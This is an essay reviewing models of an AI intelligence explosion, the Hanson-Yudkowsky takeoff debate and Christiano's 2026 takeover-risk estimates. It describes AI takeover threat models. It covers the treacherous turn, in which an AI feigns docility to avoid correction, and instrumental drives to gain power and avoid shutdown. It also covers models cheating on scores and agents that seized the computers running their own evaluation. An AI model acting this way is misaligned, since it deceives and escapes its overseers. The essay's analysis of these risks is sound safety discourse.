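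METR's time horizon is somewhat like the last column. If it became infinite, AI would do the kinds of task METR tests, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with perfect reliability at any length, but could still be poor at everything else. There is no sign of such a singularity so far, because an exponential fits the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

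The measure itself has problems, however. In January, METR (2026) published a warning by one of its main authors that people overstate its precision. In March, METR (2026) issued a correction that cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and it later marked anything above 16 hours as unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of their new report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

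### More researchers or better ones

Growth models usually avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by counting workers. In Jones's equation, research labour is a single number, so enough less able people can match any researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with the example that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to replacing a strong AI system with many copies of a weaker one.

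A large number of people can make up for a lack of talent if each has some chance of success and somebody can quickly recognize a success. If one attempt in a thousand solves a problem, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly include a solution. But if an expert needs an hour to judge each attempt, finding it could take two and a half years of full-time work. And if the people don't understand the problem at all, adding more of them won't help.

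Mathematics meets the second condition better than most subjects, because a computer can check a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by one of its models, many with formal proofs, but withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Li and colleagues note. Much of AI research is harder to check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running the same models a thousand times would mostly produce more designs that the staff would not find useful.

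Copies of one AI system also differ from a large population of people because they all begin with the same knowledge and blind spots. Bostrom's planet with a million times our population would have its 700,000 Newtons and Einsteins because people vary. Random variation and different instructions would make the copies try different things, but their ideas would probably vary less than those of 700,000 unrelated people.

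Counting workers can also mislead in the other direction. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's model of an economy of machine workers did not represent a mind smarter than any human, or the possibility that it could invent still smarter ones. Ord makes much the same complaint about the recent models. Tadepalli's model does separate ability from the number of workers, but its AI becomes more capable by doing a larger share of the tasks people can already do, and no variable represents ideas that no human could have had. So these models may exaggerate what a million copies of a mediocre researcher would achieve, and they leave out the case Good had in mind, a single researcher far better than Radford.

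### Narrow skill and broad ability

In a model by Cunningham and colleagues that separates narrow from broad capabilities, only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so the two can advance at very different speeds.

Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further gains come 10 per cent faster, so the software loop is accelerating, but adds 15 per cent less to broad ability than the doubling before. Broad ability then improves at about 0.94 times its previous pace after each doubling (1.10 × 0.85). After ten doublings, efficiency is growing 2.6 times as fast as it was at the start, while broad ability is improving only half as fast as it was.

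This could happen because developers get many of their gains from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Checking is easy in mathematics and programming, but hard when the goal is vague or success takes years to confirm. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not produce human-level performance in such fields with today's methods.

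METR's November results show a gap of this kind. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. But the models did worse than people on tasks that needed judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap between benchmarks and real work in figures from the AI companies. On tasks from their own staff's work, AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the tasks are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

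Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A 33-fold gap would also close in about 18 months if horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months. Naam's stronger evidence is that these horizons have been growing much more slowly. But OpenAI's figures cover only a few months, and its staff may hand over harder work as the models improve.

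AI research itself includes both narrow and broad tasks. It is easy to check whether a model has become cheaper to run, but not whether a new research direction or a test is a good one. If AI's judgement lags behind its other skills, that could slow the self-improvement loop as well as the rest of the economy. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds it quite plausible that, if the loop does run away, AI would soon leave today's experts far behind, but is not sure that a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back.

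### Numbers from a past run by people

Even a model with the right structure needs parameter estimates, which come from a period when people did nearly all the research. To apply these estimates to a future with AI researchers, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity called research effort. They explicitly assume that ideas get harder to find in the same way for every kind of effort.

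That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Human researchers duplicate each other's work partly because they don't know what others are doing. AI researchers could read each other's notes constantly and waste less effort, or they could all have the same idea at once and waste more. Tadepalli's model relies on a similar assumption, that the effect of better technology on the human share of research stays constant until research is almost fully automated. The old trends may not hold once the researchers change, which was Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil's graph.

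Cunningham and colleagues give a case in which an elasticity must change. In their example, training a model involves two processes, each initially using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in that process makes training as a whole about 0.5 per cent more efficient. Once the process is ten times as efficient, another 1 per cent improvement adds only about 0.09 per cent. Someone who measured the loop at the beginning might correctly report self-sustaining acceleration, but the loop would still produce only a temporary growth spurt.

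The historical record also makes causes hard to separate, because software gains that came with larger computers look like gains from research. The newest evidence has the same problem. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but that is only one of those inputs.

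Most estimates of r, the returns to research, are close to 1, so small errors in them matter a great deal. Li and colleagues use a published estimate, with a 90 per cent interval of 0.73 to 2.09, to calculate how long a software singularity would take. On one reasonable reading of that interval, there is about a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. An explosion is then certain in the model, but the average wait is infinite because r may be barely above 1. They present this as an illustration rather than a forecast.

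### What the models are good for

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a model in which world population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed last month without this happening, although the model's hyperbola had described population growth well for most of recorded history. The failure drew attention to people's choice to have fewer children, which the model had left out.

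Ord defends models of an intelligence explosion on similar grounds. A hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capability, because capability grows so much in the last stretch. The model would be useful if it predicted that stretch better than an exponential did and explained the acceleration. Physicists often treat an infinity in their equations as a sign that some neglected effect must take over before that point. An infinity in a model of AI can likewise point to neglected effects, perhaps that loops stop getting shorter or that judgement lags behind skill.

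The models also show which measurements would be useful. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning how fast efficiency improves would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues want to know which parts of the training process AI improves most, because that would help distinguish a growth spurt from something longer. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on checkable problems. If those times kept falling by a steady fraction, there would be reason to take the singular models seriously for a while. If they stopped falling, growth might continue at a frightening pace, but the main reason to expect a singularity would be gone.

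## One leader or many, and why speed is dangerous

Good's claim that people would need no further inventions depended on the machine being docile enough to tell them how to control it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a fast intelligence explosion could make that condition impossible to meet. One project might gain such a large lead that nobody could stop its system, and the system's goals might differ from those of its makers.

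### From a fast takeoff to a catastrophe

Rival projects rarely reach the same goal at the same time. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik. Bostrom compared gaps like these with the length of a takeoff. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time, but if it lasts days, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up begins.

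A simple calculation shows why. Suppose two projects improve at the same steady pace, one of them some time behind the other.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's margin with a one-week lead | With a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.3 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Month | 17 per cent | 8 times as capable |
| Week | Twice as capable | About 8,000 times |

A three-month lead would hardly matter in the slowest takeoff, at the top of the table, but might be overwhelming in the fastest, at the bottom. Bostrom thought a leader with a large enough margin could gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by inventing new weapons or disabling its rivals' computers. It could then become a "singleton", his word for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order.

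The United States is a counterexample, since it was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. Bostrom answered that governments hold back for reasons a machine might not share. Their members disagree, they fear the losses a takeover could bring, and most people don't want unlimited power.

Whether the leader's victory would be a disaster depends on its system's goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky argues for this by constructing an example, in which a program that is extremely good at working out which actions would lead to the most paperclips is connected to machinery that carries them out. Together they form a very capable agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have no reason to adopt a nicer goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips.

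This shows only that such a mind is possible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Yudkowsky adds that human values are complicated and don't reduce to one principle. People care about freedom, fairness, beauty and much else, so an AI told to "just make humans happy" would miss most of what they care about. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from his institute by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, concludes that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building one with present methods is human extinction.

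The paperclip argument doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Developers now train models on a large amount of human writing instead of writing a simple goal into a program. The resulting models have accurate information about what people value, including that they don't want to be turned into paperclips. But a model can have this information without acting on it, and training shapes behaviour only through what it rewards.

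Whatever its goal, a system will usually have reason to acquire more energy, materials, money and computing power, and to avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve that goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. An AI could therefore harm people without any ill will towards them, because in Yudkowsky's phrase they are "made of atoms that it can use for something else".

The same reasoning undermines Good's condition. A system whose goals differ from ours has good reason to behave well while it is weak, since people would otherwise correct or delete it. Once they no longer can, it can stop pretending. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A docile machine and one waiting for its chance would look the same in tests, so people could not learn from a machine's good behaviour whether its advice on control was honest.

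Instrumental convergence applies best to a system that pursues open-ended goals over long periods. An AI that translates a contract and stops has little reason to acquire a power station. The argument is therefore weaker for today's systems, but AI companies are trying to build agents that can work on their own for days, because customers will pay for them.

Yudkowsky thought an explosion could end well. He believed it was possible, though difficult, to build an AI with good goals that it would keep as it improved itself. In his view, higher returns on cognitive reinvestment make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and make what people do beforehand matter more.

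### Hanson's objection

Everything so far assumes that one system can get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson challenged that assumption in the November 2008 blog posts that open *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

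He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would improve each other, and he led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing, decades before most people used them. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up.

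Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools depend on a few big ideas and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small group can't supply them, and Hanson saw no reason why a small group of AIs could.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better mouse makes work easier for the engineer who designs the next one, but it doesn't give the engineer a better brain. He pointed instead to the evolution of human brains, which let one species take over. He called the missing factor "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Hanson answered that he could not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than teams of people with tools.

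They did agree on many of the factors that determine how far a winner gets ahead. Hanson argued that leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when one win makes the next more likely, and when the first to arrive can seize a resource and defend it easily. He argued that they shrink when firms buy from each other, share standards or learn each other's secrets. He observed that the first successful form of life seems to have wiped out all its rivals, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily in the later transitions, and thought it a good sign for the future.

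Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011. Afterwards, Hanson said he thought their disagreement depended on whether the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are few and powerful or many and small. If one insight can transform a mind, whoever finds it can get far ahead of everyone else. But if minds are mostly large collections of specific knowledge and skills, progress will be spread across many contributors, who will trade the results.

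### Local and distributed explosions

Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2013 with a puzzle about countries. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should get steadily further ahead of the rest, yet China's economy was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia's at about 3. Knowledge crosses borders, so China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Our ancestors did get further ahead of chimpanzees, because their useful mutations could not spread into the chimpanzee population.

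So whether AI is more like countries or species depends on how easily improvements pass from one system to another. Yudkowsky described the two extremes.

| | Local explosion | Distributed explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too different to share improvements | Similar enough to trade knowledge and code |
| Projects | Few, and mostly secret | Many, with most innovations for sale |
| Source of gains | The leading AI's work on itself | The whole economy of AIs and researchers |
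| As a system grows | It keeps pursuing one set of goals | It splits into parts with their own goals |
| Those behind | Fall further behind | Catch up by buying what others know |
| Result | One system can restrain all the others | A lot of trade and no global coordination |

In the distributed case, an AI would gain much more from selling an idea to thousands of others than from using it itself, just as Stephen King gains more from selling his novels than from keeping them.

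A real explosion could mix these features. But Yudkowsky argued that large enough returns would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions. In his deliberately absurd example, a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after somebody finds it, and the runner-up is unlikely to find it in the same five seconds. More seriously, he thought the last stretch of an explosion might turn a seven-day lead into a wide technological gap.

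He also warned against calling the distributed case safer. Many competing AIs that nobody coordinates could be as indifferent to people as a single AI, and nobody would be able to stop them.

### What has happened since

AI's development has shown that Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. Yudkowsky was right that very general methods would matter a great deal. Hanson had praised Cyc, a long-running project in which people entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Today's models have a vast stock of knowledge, as he expected, but they learned it from text using one general method. The same models write code, prove theorems and discuss poetry.

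Google researchers published the Transformer, the biggest insight behind today's leading AI systems, and every leading company now builds on it. Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff assumed that designs would be too different to share improvements, but in this respect they have become more alike.

The leading developers are also close together. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and only three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's. The best models that anyone can download are only months behind. On Hanson's reading, leaky information should produce small gaps like these.

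Leading models cost so much that a hidden UberTool is hard to imagine, since a company needs investors, customers and chipmakers long before its system can do without them. The cost also keeps the number of serious competitors small, which, by Hanson's own list, makes it easier for one to get far ahead. And the leading companies have become more secretive, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report suggest.

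The evidence so far favors Hanson, but it comes from a period in which people did most of the research, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about the period after that. If progress speeds up, the leaders could stay the same few months apart while the gap in their abilities grows enormously.

### Danger without a winner

Ord gives four reasons to fear rapid self-improvement, and three of them don't depend on anyone winning. The other is the widening gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

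Speed is also dangerous because AI would probably accelerate the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. A company can develop better software in its own data centre, but safety research, internal debate and new laws all need people to understand what is happening. Suppose a worrying result takes three months to investigate properly. If progress were ten times faster than it has been recently, models would improve in those three months by as much as they now do in two and a half years, and the investigators would be reporting on a system that nobody used any more.

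Ord also fears that a single AI with bad goals could corrupt every system after it. An AI that helps train its successor could deliberately pass on its goals, and the successor could do the same. People would then have to catch the problem in the first such system, because later ones would be more capable and might be better at hiding it.

Speed is also dangerous because it leaves less chance to learn from mistakes. If each new model is only a little more capable than the last, people can see moderately powerful systems go moderately wrong and prepare for worse. Large jumps in capability would skip those systems. This problem applies to ten competing companies as much as to one, and competition could make it worse if each company were afraid to pause and study its models.

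These reasons suggest different remedies from Bostrom's worry about a single winner. Ord mentions close monitoring, keeping people in real control, monthly limits on capability gains, mandatory pauses at set capability levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. A monthly limit would address all four reasons, because it keeps jumps small and gaps narrow no matter who is ahead, but it would require a reliable measure of capability, which nobody has.

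### Matter, rivals and time

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a quantity of power. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that his own argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that later models will be more intelligent still and will at some point surpass people.

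Alexander's reply addresses Pinker's point about the definition but not his stronger point about the need for experiments. An AI developing new weapons would still have to wait for tests, as in Yudkowsky's protein scenario. That delay counts heavily against the story in which an AI rules the world within days. It offers much less protection against an AI that breaks into computers or persuades people to act for it, because the computers and the people already exist.

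Others argue that competition would keep AI in check. Hanson later pointed out that large organizations are already superintelligent compared with any individual, and that competition between them keeps them tolerable. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that AIs will be far more intelligent than any organization, so our ability to direct groups of humans is little evidence that we could direct AIs. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Prakash Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but he doesn't expect doom because he sees AI as a multiplayer game in which somebody has to pay for every data centre.

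Someone has to pay for AI, and while it depends on paying customers, its owners have a strong reason to keep it useful to those customers. This is good evidence against a sudden escape by an unwatched system, but it doesn't justify a probability of zero, since an AI could also steal computing power or earn its own money. Competition protects people only while the competitors need them. Firms and governments have restrained each other partly because each depends on human workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and full automation would remove that dependence.

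The most reassuring objection is that there will be time to correct mistakes. So far companies have found many faults in their systems while the harm was small, and fixed some of them. That record gives grounds for hope if progress stays gradual, but it doesn't show that progress will stay gradual, which is the point in dispute.

### Christiano's warning and a sceptic's answer

In 2018 Christiano argued that AI would transform the world gradually enough to give people some warning. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that the warning had come, and that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. The lecture was the first of three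 that Christiano and Wiblin published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026).

He said that he had no quantitative model and that any number was a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly even. He hoped that realistic precautions would make the chance much lower, but still thought it exceptionally high.

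A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. In September he had put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

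He changed his mind partly because of the speed of AI progress. Infobae reports that over two months he raised his estimate of the probability that this progress would keep accelerating from one half to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the evidence. He was struck by October's results in mathematics, which he thought exceeded those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his caveat that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, though it also attracts more attention and money.

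Christiano also argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that some learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalize cheating. In one incident this year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed greatly, though, in that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no goal of going further.

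Christiano's main proposal treats leaks as a danger, whereas Hanson was optimistic about them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Such leaks keep any one company from getting far ahead, but they also mean that a company that found its system going wrong could not safely slow down, because whoever had stolen its methods might overtake it. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which he thinks may take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view.

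Ege Erdil gave a sceptical answer later that month in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the study that found the returns to software research hard to measure. He said he differs from Christiano mainly over how likely a software intelligence explosion is. He thinks the evidence justifies only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of one within three years and that it is too early to pause. His middle estimate for full automation is 2040.

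Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for enormous amounts of data to disappear once progress accelerates. He is assuming the acceleration that Erdil doubts, so his reply is unlikely to persuade Erdil.

Erdil's estimate is only a few times lower than Kokotajlo's, which is above 50 per cent, and Patel reports that both men thought even the lower figure called for a serious plan, possibly including a treaty with China. Their forecasts for next year differ much more. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
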